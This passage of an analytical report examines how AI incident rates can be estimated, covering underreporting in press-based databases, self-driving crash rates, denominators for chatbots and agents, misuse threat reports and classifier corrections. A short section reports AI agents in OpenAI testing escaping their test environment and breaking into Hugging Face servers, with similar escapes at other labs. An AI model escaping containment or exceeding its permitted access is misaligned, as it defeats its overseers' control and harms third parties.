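The definitions also differ on whether near misses count. The draft ISO standard covers events that "can result in harm", explicitly including near misses. NIST's working definition for misuse and malfunction incidents requires actual harm. Uber's cars running red lights would therefore be an incident under the ISO draft, a hazard under the OECD's definitions, and neither a misuse nor a malfunction incident under NIST's.

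These efforts would make incident descriptions easier to compare, but they would improve the counts much less. Before the European gas companies could pool their records, they also had to agree on thresholds, units and how to treat doubtful cases. An AI database could set similar rules for a narrow type of harm, for example by counting each person injured by a self-driving car once, on the date of the injury, but there is no prospect yet of a comparable rule for AI incidents in general.

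## How many AI incidents go unreported?

Nobody knows what share of incidents goes unreported for most kinds of AI harm. Estimating it requires a second record that does not depend on the press, and California has one for self-driving cars. Companies that test these cars on the state's public roads must report every collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days or face penalties. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used these reports to check the AI Incident Database (AIID). This appears to be the only direct test of its kind.

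### Press reports against mandatory reports

AIID lists 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in 57% of the months. The paper compares AIID's monthly counts with the DMV's over 85 months, but it dates this overlap from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months, so either the dates or the total must be wrong. AIID's count never exceeded four incidents in a month, while the DMV's reached 22 collisions.

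If AIID captured a steady share of collisions, its count would rise and fall with the DMV's. The correlation between the two was only 0.123, so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Late press reports could hide a closer relationship, so the team shifted the AIID series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a delay of two months, and it was not statistically significant. With 85 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.21 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

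The team also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and trend of incidents. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. This comparison slightly understates how well AIID matches the DMV record, because AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months and the DMV had no months in the corresponding phase, so those months could not match. In the other 39 months the phases agreed 13 times, against about eight expected by chance, which is still too poor a match to rely on.

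The clearest failure came after October 2023, when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. AIID's count rose over the next six months because the suspension and the accident behind it attracted heavy press coverage. The rise was small enough to be chance, but anyone relying on AIID would have missed the fall in collisions.

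Some of the disagreement arises because the records cover different events. The DMV counts collisions of test vehicles in California, however minor. AIID's 75 incidents come from several places and include near misses, software faults, incidents with human-supervised Teslas, and a 2017 case involving the Waze navigation app and a wildfire. The DMV record contains 793 collisions, more than ten times the number of AIID incidents, but this ratio is not a reporting rate. Finding the rate would require checking which of the 793 collisions appear in AIID, and the study compared only monthly totals.

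The team argues that experts can still learn from AIID. They identified Waymo's arrival in California in 2016, Cruise's in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023 from AIID entries, without using the DMV data. But they already knew the industry's history, so this is weak evidence that someone without that knowledge could spot such changes in the database. These are also changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how often each one crashed.

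### Why the missing share varies

An incident enters a news-based database only if a journalist hears of it and considers it worth a story. This favours dramatic events and those reported in English, while slow or diffuse harms tend to be missing, as Mengesha and colleagues note. A famous company's failure is also more newsworthy than the same failure at an obscure supplier.

*Whose Risks Count?* examined 1,901 AI incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that the companies had disclosed fewer than 2% of the incidents in those reports. The reports mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. Companies write these reports for investors, so they write about harms that could cost them money.

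The size of the gap therefore depends on the harm. It can be large even for car crashes. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) notes that in September 2023 AIID contained 547 incidents of every kind, while reported crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot alone had passed 736. The gap is far larger for chatbots. AIID has six individual self-harm cases for 2025, compared with an estimated 4 million harmful conversations. Most of those conversations presumably led to no injury, which is one reason no newspaper covered them.

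A single correction factor cannot account for differences in reporting rates between types of harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI systems cause 100 deaths and 10,000 minor injuries in a year, and that the press reports 80% of the deaths and 1% of the injuries. The database then contains 80 deaths and 100 injuries, or 180 of the 10,100 harms, so the correct overall factor is about 56. Applied to the deaths alone, that factor would give an estimate of almost 4,500 instead of 100. It would also give the wrong total if the mix of harms changed. If injuries doubled the next year and deaths stayed the same, the database would contain 280 harms, and the factor would give an estimate of about 15,700 instead of 20,100.

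The share of incidents that get reported can also change while the harm stays the same. Among the deepfake incidents that the AIID study examined, a rise of one standard deviation in web searches for "deepfake" was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, after adjusting for how widely available the software was. This association could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but an effect of that size would almost double the count without any additional harm.

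### Correcting for late reports

The easiest gap to repair is the delay in recording incidents, because it closes as late cases are added. Self-driving incidents entered AIID an average of 170 days after they happened. A curve fitted to these delays implies a median of about 17 days, so a minority of cases that took months or years raised the average.

Because of these delays, the latest months always look safer than they were. Analysts correct for this by dividing a recent month's count by the share of reports that has normally arrived by then. If 20% of incidents usually appear within the first month, and the database has four so far, the estimate is

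4 ÷ 0.20 = 20 incidents.

Epidemiologists call this nowcasting. For the most recent month of deepfake incidents, the team multiplied the count by up to five, so a single additional report could add five incidents to the estimate.

The method assumes that future delays will resemble past ones. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took years to enter AIID, while the median delay after 2021 was one day, so a correction based on the older cases would have greatly inflated recent counts. The method also cannot account for incidents that nobody ever reports, which probably make up most of the missing incidents.

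### Estimating the total from two databases

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then catching a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch shows what share of the whole population they marked. The method is called capture-recapture, and epidemiologists use it with two lists of patients. If the first list has n₁ cases, the second has n₂ and m cases appear on both, the estimated total is

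N = (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m.

Suppose that one AI database lists 60 incidents of some type, another lists 50, and 30 appear in both. The second database found 30 of the first one's 60, or half. If it also found half of all incidents, there must have been 100:

N = (60 × 50) ÷ 30 = 100.

The databases list 80 different incidents between them, so the estimate implies that both missed 20.

This works only if being in one database does not make an incident more likely to be in the other. Public AI databases clearly violate this condition, because AIID and AIAAIC both rely on media reports, as Dixon and Frase point out, and some of AIID's incidents came from AIAAIC. Suppose that 1,000 incidents happened in the example, but only 100 reached the news. If both databases draw on the same news, they can still list 60 and 50 incidents with 30 in common. The formula still gives 100, but this is an estimate of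 how many incidents made the news and does not count the other 900.

Missed matches cause the opposite error. If an analyst fails to match half of the 30 shared incidents because the two databases describe them differently, m falls to 15 and the estimate doubles to 200. This can happen because the databases share few fields and differ on what counts as one incident. *Whose Risks Count?* had to group the records of three databases before it could count 9,001 separate incidents. An analyst cannot assume that the two errors cancel out, because nobody knows the size of either.

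Capture-recapture would be more useful if the second list came from somewhere other than the press, such as hospital records or insurance claims. The DMV's collision reports could serve as that list for self-driving cars, although a nearly complete record makes the estimate unnecessary.

### Using a range instead

If the unreported share is unknown, analysts can at least work out what follows from a plausible range. With an unreported share of u,

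true count = recorded count ÷ (1 − u).

If 99% of incidents go unreported, the true count is a hundred times the recorded one. The table combines this formula with the 95% Poisson interval for chance variation, which runs from 4.8 to 18.4 for ten recorded incidents and from 81 to 122 for a hundred.

| Unreported share | Range for 10 recorded incidents | Range for 100 recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
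| Known to be 50% | 10 to 37 | 162 to 244 |
| Between 50% and 90% | 10 to 184 | 162 to 1,220 |
| Between 50% and 99% | 10 to 1,840 | 162 to 12,200 |

Recording ten times as many incidents narrows the range for the incident rate considerably if we know what share of incidents goes unreported. But if that share could be anywhere from 50% to 99%, a hundred recorded incidents still leave the upper limit of the range 75 times the lower one. Finding out what share goes unreported would therefore help much more than collecting more press reports.

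The economist Charles Manski developed a stricter approach that assumes nothing about the missing cases, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* suggests using it with incident databases. Suppose a company has used an AI system for 1,000 decisions and knows the outcome of 800, of which eight caused harm. The share of all decisions that caused harm is then between 0.8%, if none of the other 200 did, and 20.8%, if all of them did. The width of this range always equals the share of unknown outcomes, here 20 percentage points.

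That range reflects the uncertainty accurately but is usually too wide to act on. Calculating it also requires the total number of decisions, which public databases don't have, so they can't provide this kind of upper limit.

### Is a database count at least a minimum?

Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a "hard lower bound" on harm, reasoning that there cannot be less harm than people have already recorded. This is true only if every entry is a separate, genuine event that fits the definition, and their own search for chatbot conversations about self-harm shows how easily that condition can fail.

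The OECD's 77 matches for 2025 came down to three individual cases involving four harms, so taking 77 as the minimum would have overstated it about twentyfold. AIID's minimum of 10,014 conversations came almost entirely from two general accounts, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's figure describes users' state of mind, not the chatbot's replies, so it cannot be used to set a minimum for harmful replies. Unverified allegations can also inflate a minimum.

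After an analyst removes such entries, the number left is a reasonable minimum. But a minimum of a few cases is of little use when the best estimate is 4 million, and Mengesha and colleagues accept that, at current reporting levels, the minimum usually has little effect on their results.

### What aviation and medical devices show

Larger and older reporting systems have the same limits. American pilots, air traffic controllers and others voluntarily report safety problems in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA treats the number of reports about a problem as a minimum for how often it occurs, but warns users not to use that number to infer how common the problem is, because people choose what to report.

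The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Manufacturers must submit them, and doctors and patients can do so voluntarily. The FDA warns that the reports alone cannot show how often a device fails or whether one device is safer than another. Many events go unreported, the agency has not verified that the device caused each reported event, and the reports do not show how often people use the device.

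Both systems are valuable for discovering hazards, which takes only one good report. Calculating a frequency takes much more, and the FDA's experience shows that a legal duty to report is not enough. British offshore leak records come closer to supporting that calculation because operators report under fixed thresholds and somebody also counts the equipment. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. They recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports under common rules. This would probably catch more incidents, but it would also mix records with very different reporting rates.

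### Reporting duties in late 2026

Several laws now require AI companies to report incidents, or soon will. The table sets them beside California's rule for self-driving cars.

| Law | Status in November 2026 | What companies must report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | In force | Serious incidents | EU AI Office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Serious incidents | National authorities |
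| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | State Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | State authorities |
| California's self-driving test rules | In force | Every collision | DMV |

The reporting duty for high-risk systems matters most for base rates because it covers AI in ordinary uses such as recruitment and education. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment moved the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Few reports are likely before then, and the public may learn little even afterwards. Mengesha and colleagues note that no EU body has to combine or publish the reports, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves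 out many harms most people would consider serious.

California's law applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include theft of a model or loss of control over it that leads to death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls.

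In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that three of the four categories of reportable incident in California's AI safety law clearly did not apply. The fourth requires deception that "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it was doubtful whether the attack met that test. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards. None of these events triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

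The public knows about the attack because OpenAI disclosed it. When California's attorney general sued the company in November, he called it "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also complained that OpenAI had not given details of dozens of the others (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The figure of 80 comes from one side of a lawsuit and has no published definition, so it cannot serve as *n* in a frequency. It does suggest that a law with a lower threshold would record many incidents.

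No count of reports made under SB 53 appears to have been published by November 2026. The Office of Emergency Services must report to the state legislature and the governor, but the law requires it to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A count of zero would support an upper bound on the frequency of catastrophic incidents only if developers had recognised and reported every one, and it would provide no information about smaller failures.

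California may lower the reporting threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, urges the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), in Random Lengths News, describes recommendations the governor released on 18 November, which include wider incident reporting and independent safety testing. If the state adopts them, the threshold it chooses will matter more for base rates than the number of companies covered. The DMV record is useful because companies must report scraped bumpers as well as fatal crashes.

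## What should AI incidents be divided by?

When the number of AI incidents doubles, the incident rate may have fallen, stayed the same or risen, depending on how much use of the systems changed. In a hypothetical example, an AI service causes 100 incidents in a year in which people use it 10 million times, a rate of 10 incidents per million uses. The next year it causes 200 incidents. The table shows three possible levels of use for that second year.

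| Uses in the second year | Incidents | Incidents per million uses | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 200 | 5 | Halved |
| 20 million | 200 | 10 | None |
| 12.5 million | 200 | 16 | Up 60% |

In the first row each use has become half as dangerous, although there are twice as many incidents.

### Crashes per mile

Santoro treats self-driving cars as the exception to the missing denominator, since their incidents are usually divided by miles driven. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company publishes the following crash rates per million miles, which include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

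| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles. The whole interval is still far below the human rate, which would have produced about 58 crashes.

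Waymo calculates the human rate from police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, as Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues also did. People fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

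The two rates must also count the same thing. In 2022 American drivers had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

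### Disputes over the human comparison

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that insurers fund, checked Waymo's advantage by a different route. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did not estimate how many crashes people fail to report. Instead they read the descriptions of self-driving crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 relevant crashes, only 159 passed or might have passed this test. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of them, over about 50 million miles:

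64 crashes ÷ 50 million miles = 1.28 per million miles.

Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its injury-crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly the advantage that Waymo reports. But Teoh and colleagues give 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, while the company gives 0.67 and 3.77. Both of the company's figures are about two and a half times as high, partly because it counts minor injuries that Teoh and colleagues would exclude and corrects for unreported human crashes. The studies also cover different years and areas. The crash rates needed to calculate risk are therefore much less well established than the comparison between Waymo and human drivers.

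Results for single cities are less certain. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on two crashes. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so its cars there could be far safer than human drivers or several times as dangerous.

Critics have also asked whether a mile in an empty robotaxi should count the same as a mile with a passenger. Nobody was inside 31 of Waymo's 64 crashed cars, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes. Empty cars therefore probably don't explain most of the advantage. But measuring a passenger's risk would require injuries per passenger-mile, and Waymo does not publish separate mileage figures for cars with and without passengers.

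There is also a dispute over which drivers to compare the cars with. The average driver is sometimes drunk or distracted, and robotaxis may mostly replace professional drivers. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* compared Waymo with the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars, and reported that Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes but a higher rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*, reports that the researchers have since retracted the safety comparison because of discrepancies in the city's crash data and definitions. The question remains open, since Waymo says that no public data source gives both crashes and mileage for professional drivers.

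Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare Waymo's rate reliably with that of human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million driverless miles, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. Waymo still does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers even its current mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison.

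Nobody can make even these comparisons for other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that passed or might have passed the test, but nobody can calculate a crash rate from them without Cruise's mileage. Santoro's exception therefore depends largely on one company's decision to publish its mileage.

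### A decline that may be chance

California does collect mileage from companies that test self-driving cars there. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, whose comparison of press and official crash counts found almost no relationship, also used this mileage to calculate a trend. From December 2020 to November 2024 AIID recorded 39 incidents, while companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California:

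39 incidents ÷ 23.4 million miles = 1.67 per million miles.

The number of incidents stayed roughly flat, while the monthly rate fell by an average of 0.023 per million miles each month. Over four years that adds up to 1.1, a large drop for a rate that averaged 1.67. But the data do not establish that the rate fell, because if the true rate had been constant, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). The paper interprets the result as a sign that growing use, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents, and the data are consistent with that interpretation.

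The numerator and denominator also cover different places, because some incidents happened outside California while all the miles were driven inside it. If companies expanded faster in other states, the calculated rate could rise even if every car became safer.

### Harms per output, decision or patient

Exposure to AI in medicine can be counted in several ways, whereas driving has an obvious unit. A hospital's AI system may calculate risk scores all day, while doctors see only some of them and act on fewer. Santoro describes three possible denominators: the number of model outputs, the number of decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and the number of patient encounters in which an AI system is active.

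The choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that two hospitals each record 20 harms to patients in a year.

| Denominator | Hospital A | Harms per million | Hospital B | Harms per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 2,000,000 | 10 | 4,000,000 | 5 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 100,000 | 200 | 100,000 | 200 |
| Patient encounters | 20,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

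Hospital B looks twice as safe per output, equally safe per decision and half as safe per patient. Its software produces four times as many outputs for each patient, and most of these may have no effect on care. A supplier could lower its incident rate per output by making the software recalculate every score more often.

The AI-assisted decision is the best of these units for most purposes, because it counts the moments when the system can change treatment. Hospitals could record these decisions, but Santoro notes that most electronic health records do not mark which ones involved AI. Patient encounters are easier to estimate from existing records, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that determined the diagnosis. Outputs are the hardest to connect to harm, because current systems cannot trace which of hundreds of outputs contributed to a patient's injury.

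None of these rates would show that AI caused the harm. Some patients fare badly after any decision, so researchers would have to compare the rates with those for similar patients whose doctors worked without AI. Santoro also wants hospitals to break down the denominator by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. If a system harms one small group of patients ten times as often as everyone else, the overall rate may barely change.

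### GitHub stars as a stand-in for deepfakes

For deepfakes, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* bases its estimate of exposure on stars, the public bookmarks that programmers leave on the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper adds up the stars of eight deepfake programs, such as FaceSwap and Roop, and halves the weight of each star every 24 months to allow for tools going out of date. A star that is *a* months old thus counts as

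0.5^(a/24).

If a program gained 10,000 stars four years ago, they now count as 2,500. The paper rescales the total to an index from 10 to 100 and puts it into a model of how many incidents to expect each month:

expected incidents = index × e^(trend + media attention).

"Trend" stands for a constant and a curve over time, and "media attention" reflects web searches for "deepfake". Doubling the index doubles the expected number of incidents if nothing else changes. The paper measures how far the number of recorded incidents is above or below this expectation.

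The index tracks programmers' interest in a few free tools. Someone who bookmarks a tool may never use it. The index also misses people who use the tools without a GitHub account, even if they make thousands of fakes, and fraudsters who clone voices through commercial websites. Rescaling the index to run from 10 to 100 also distorts growth, because the index can rise at most tenfold even if the use of deepfakes rises a thousandfold.

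Adjustment reverses the trend in the most recent data. AIID recorded 6.7 deepfake incidents a month from January 2023 to January 2025 and 13.2 a month from February to September 2025, yet the adjusted signal fell from 0.69 standard deviations above its long-term average to 0.05. The paper suggests that incidents per unit of available tools had returned to their earlier level, but leaves open whether the danger fell or the denominator simply grew faster than the incident count.

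Alternatively, a signal near the average may only mean that incidents per star rose about as fast as the model predicted, since its trend already allows for an accelerating rise.

Changing the half-life to 6 or 12 months does not remove the paper's main finding, a lasting rise that began in late 2021 or early 2022. But all these versions divide incidents reported in the press by stars, which programmers use as bookmarks, so their agreement cannot show whether stars track use. The paper acknowledges that its result describes how reports of deepfakes changed relative to the availability of tools, not how risky deepfakes are.

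Santoro mentions three better denominators: the number of synthetic files people generate, the number of people who see them, and the number of situations in which a fake could do harm. But nobody keeps a register of any of these.

### Units for chatbots and agents

A general-purpose model can answer a medical question, write a program or, as an agent, carry out a long series of actions by itself, so no single unit suits all of its uses.

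| Unit | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User | Harms that build up over time, such as dependence on a chatbot | An occasional user counts as much as someone who talks to it for hours a day |
| Conversation | Harmful advice | One conversation may contain a single question and another may last for weeks |
| Token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes | Measuring total computing activity | Longer answers lower the rate without preventing any harm |
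| Task | Mistakes by agents | A task may take an agent a minute or several days |
| Agent-hour | Harms that can arise whenever an agent is running | A faster agent takes more actions in each hour |

An ordinary upgrade can move these rates in opposite directions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent performs 1,000 tasks and causes harm in ten. Each task takes an hour and 10,000 tokens. The next version also causes harm in ten of 1,000 tasks, but each task takes half an hour and 40,000 tokens. The rate per task is unchanged, the rate per token has fallen by three quarters, and the rate per agent-hour has doubled. A customer who hires the agent to do a fixed amount of work faces the same risk with either version, so the rate per task is the one to use.

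Developers already hold much of this information. They charge by subscription and by token, so they count accounts and tokens. Their servers can also record conversations and how long an agent runs. Tasks are harder to count because somebody has to decide where one ends and the next begins. When another company builds a product on a model, the developer can count the tokens but may not know how many people use the product. Nobody has total usage figures for models that anyone can download and run.

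The companies have published much less, mainly totals for all uses together. OpenAI said that in July 2025 about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, and Google said later that year that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. On OpenAI's figures, one harm in every million messages would mean 18,000 harms a week, or about 26 per million users. But the totals do not show how many messages asked for medical advice, so they cannot be the denominator for a rate of harmful medical advice. Developers do not appear to publish comparable totals for agent tasks or agent-hours.

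### When a few users carry most of the danger

Dividing by conversations works best if each one has a similar chance of causing harm. For deliberate misuse that is plainly untrue. If a share *s* of conversations comes from dangerous users, the average rate is

rate = s × r_d + (1 − s) × r_o,

where r_d is the rate of harm in dangerous users' conversations and r_o the rate in everyone else's. The average can change because the model changed or because the mix of users did.

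Suppose that 100 fraudsters each hold 100 conversations a month with a chatbot, and that one conversation in 200 leads to a successful fraud. That makes 50 victims a month. Everyone else holds 100 million harmless conversations a month, so the rate is 0.5 frauds per million conversations. If ordinary use doubles, the rate falls to 0.25, but the number of victims stays at 50. If another 100 fraudsters then arrive, the number of victims doubles to 100, although total use grows by only 0.005%. A forecast based on the growth in total conversations would have been wrong about both changes.

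Dividing by the number of dangerous users would give a steadier rate, but a company can count only those it detects. Counting only conversations on a relevant topic, such as bank transfers, is easier and still excludes most irrelevant use. If five people caused all 50 frauds, the frauds are not independent, so a Poisson interval for 50 events would be far too narrow.

The risk from agents may be concentrated in a few deployments. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own tests, so the number of customer conversations with ChatGPT that month doesn't help estimate how likely the attack was. A more useful denominator would be the hours that similarly capable agents spent in tests where they could reach the internet.

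## Can misuse reports and usage logs yield rates?

An AI developer is better placed than any outsider to calculate a misuse rate because it can investigate offenders on its own service and knows the service's total usage. Developers publish a good deal about offenders in threat reports, but these rarely include total usage. A rate therefore has to come from the usage logs, where a developer can count both the conversations its detection system flags and all the others.

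### What the threat reports contain

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and propaganda. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". Counting them would therefore show only how many cases the company decided to write about.

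OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that produced social media posts about American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI does not say how many accounts it banned. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* points out that OpenAI also gave no number when it announced bans in October on further groups traced to Russia and Iran.

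OpenAI did give a count for a different kind of misuse in November. Each week it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in campaigns to copy its models, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). One campaign may run many accounts, so this is not a count of independent offenders.

The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of the company's Gemini models and of other companies' tools. For the May edition, Google combined evidence from Gemini with its own research and investigations by its security firm Mandiant. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* summarizes the February edition, which also mostly describes what named groups were doing. The wide scope is useful to defenders, but Google has no usage logs for other companies' tools, so its usage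 figures could not serve as the denominator for all these cases.

Microsoft (2026) lists ten takeaways from its latest *Digital Defense Report*. They describe AI as making attacks faster and cheaper but don't count AI-assisted attacks. The previous year's edition reported that Microsoft identified more than 200 instances of AI-generated content from hostile states in July 2025, over four times as many as in July 2024, according to California Insider's *Microsoft*. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how much content Microsoft examined each July.

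### Why better detection raises the count

A count of offenders, like a count of incidents, depends on the share that is detected. Suppose a service has 1,000 offenders and its developer detects 20% of them, or 200. The next year the service has 800 offenders, but a better detection system finds half of them, so the count doubles to 400 even though the actual number of offenders has fallen by a fifth.

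Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company finds cases through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. A tip from another company could therefore add a dozen accounts to a month's count even if misuse itself had not changed.

Changes in detection can also distort the mix of cases. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the offender's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second.

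Guru and colleagues interpret this mainly as a real shift towards more dangerous use, though they accept that better detection may have contributed. Better detection could in principle explain the whole change. The ratio of riskier to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.50 in the first half to about 1.28 in the second. The same population of offenders would have produced both ratios if Anthropic had become 2.5 times better at finding riskier offenders and no better at finding the rest.

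An improvement that large and selective may be unlikely, and Guru and colleagues also saw more offenders asking for help inside networks they had already entered. But this evidence comes from the same 832 accounts, which Anthropic selected from a larger set of banned accounts because they had enough detail to classify.

### Rates calculated from logs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users and messages that showed signs of distress, which OpenAI defined with clinicians. A developer could calculate a misuse rate in the same way, using total users or messages as the denominator.

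| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The shares of users are three to seven times the shares of messages, so the choice of unit matters here too. The two suicide figures also have different definitions, since the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.

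OpenAI says these estimates are initial and may change materially as its methods improve. It does not report the sample size or its detection system's error rates.

Because these shares describe users and not ChatGPT's replies, the number of harms depends on two further quantities:

harms = sensitive conversations × share with a bad reply × share of bad replies that lead to harm.

OpenAI estimates the first quantity. For the second, it reports only a 65% reduction in replies about suicide and self-harm that fall short of its standards. The share of bad replies could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and the number of harms would differ tenfold between the two cases. OpenAI gives no figure for the third quantity.

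OpenAI reports that in a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader judged 91% of its new model's replies acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous model. But OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, and it says the error rates do not represent normal use. So multiplying the 9% failure rate by the number of sensitive conversations on ChatGPT would probably overstate the number of bad replies.

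Human graders also sometimes disagree about what counts as a bad reply. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies on the three subjects and agreed with one another in 71% to 77% of cases.

### Correcting for an imperfect classifier

A service with billions of messages has to use a classifier, a program that flags conversations that show a given sign. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of other conversations that it does not flag.

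If *p* is the true share of real cases, the classifier flags some conversations correctly and others by mistake:

flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose that a classifier flags 0.1% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 80%. With a specificity of 99.95%, the true share is

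(0.001 + 0.9995 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.9995 − 1) = 0.0005 ÷ 0.7995 = 0.00063, or about 0.063%.

If the specificity is 99.9%, the numerator is 0.001 + 0.999 − 1 = 0, so the true share is also 0. The table shows the results for a million conversations, of which the classifier flags 1,000.

| Specificity | False alarms | Real cases flagged | Real cases in total | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 0.125% |
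| 99.99% | 100 | 900 | 1,125 | 0.113% |
| 99.95% | 500 | 500 | 625 | 0.063% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

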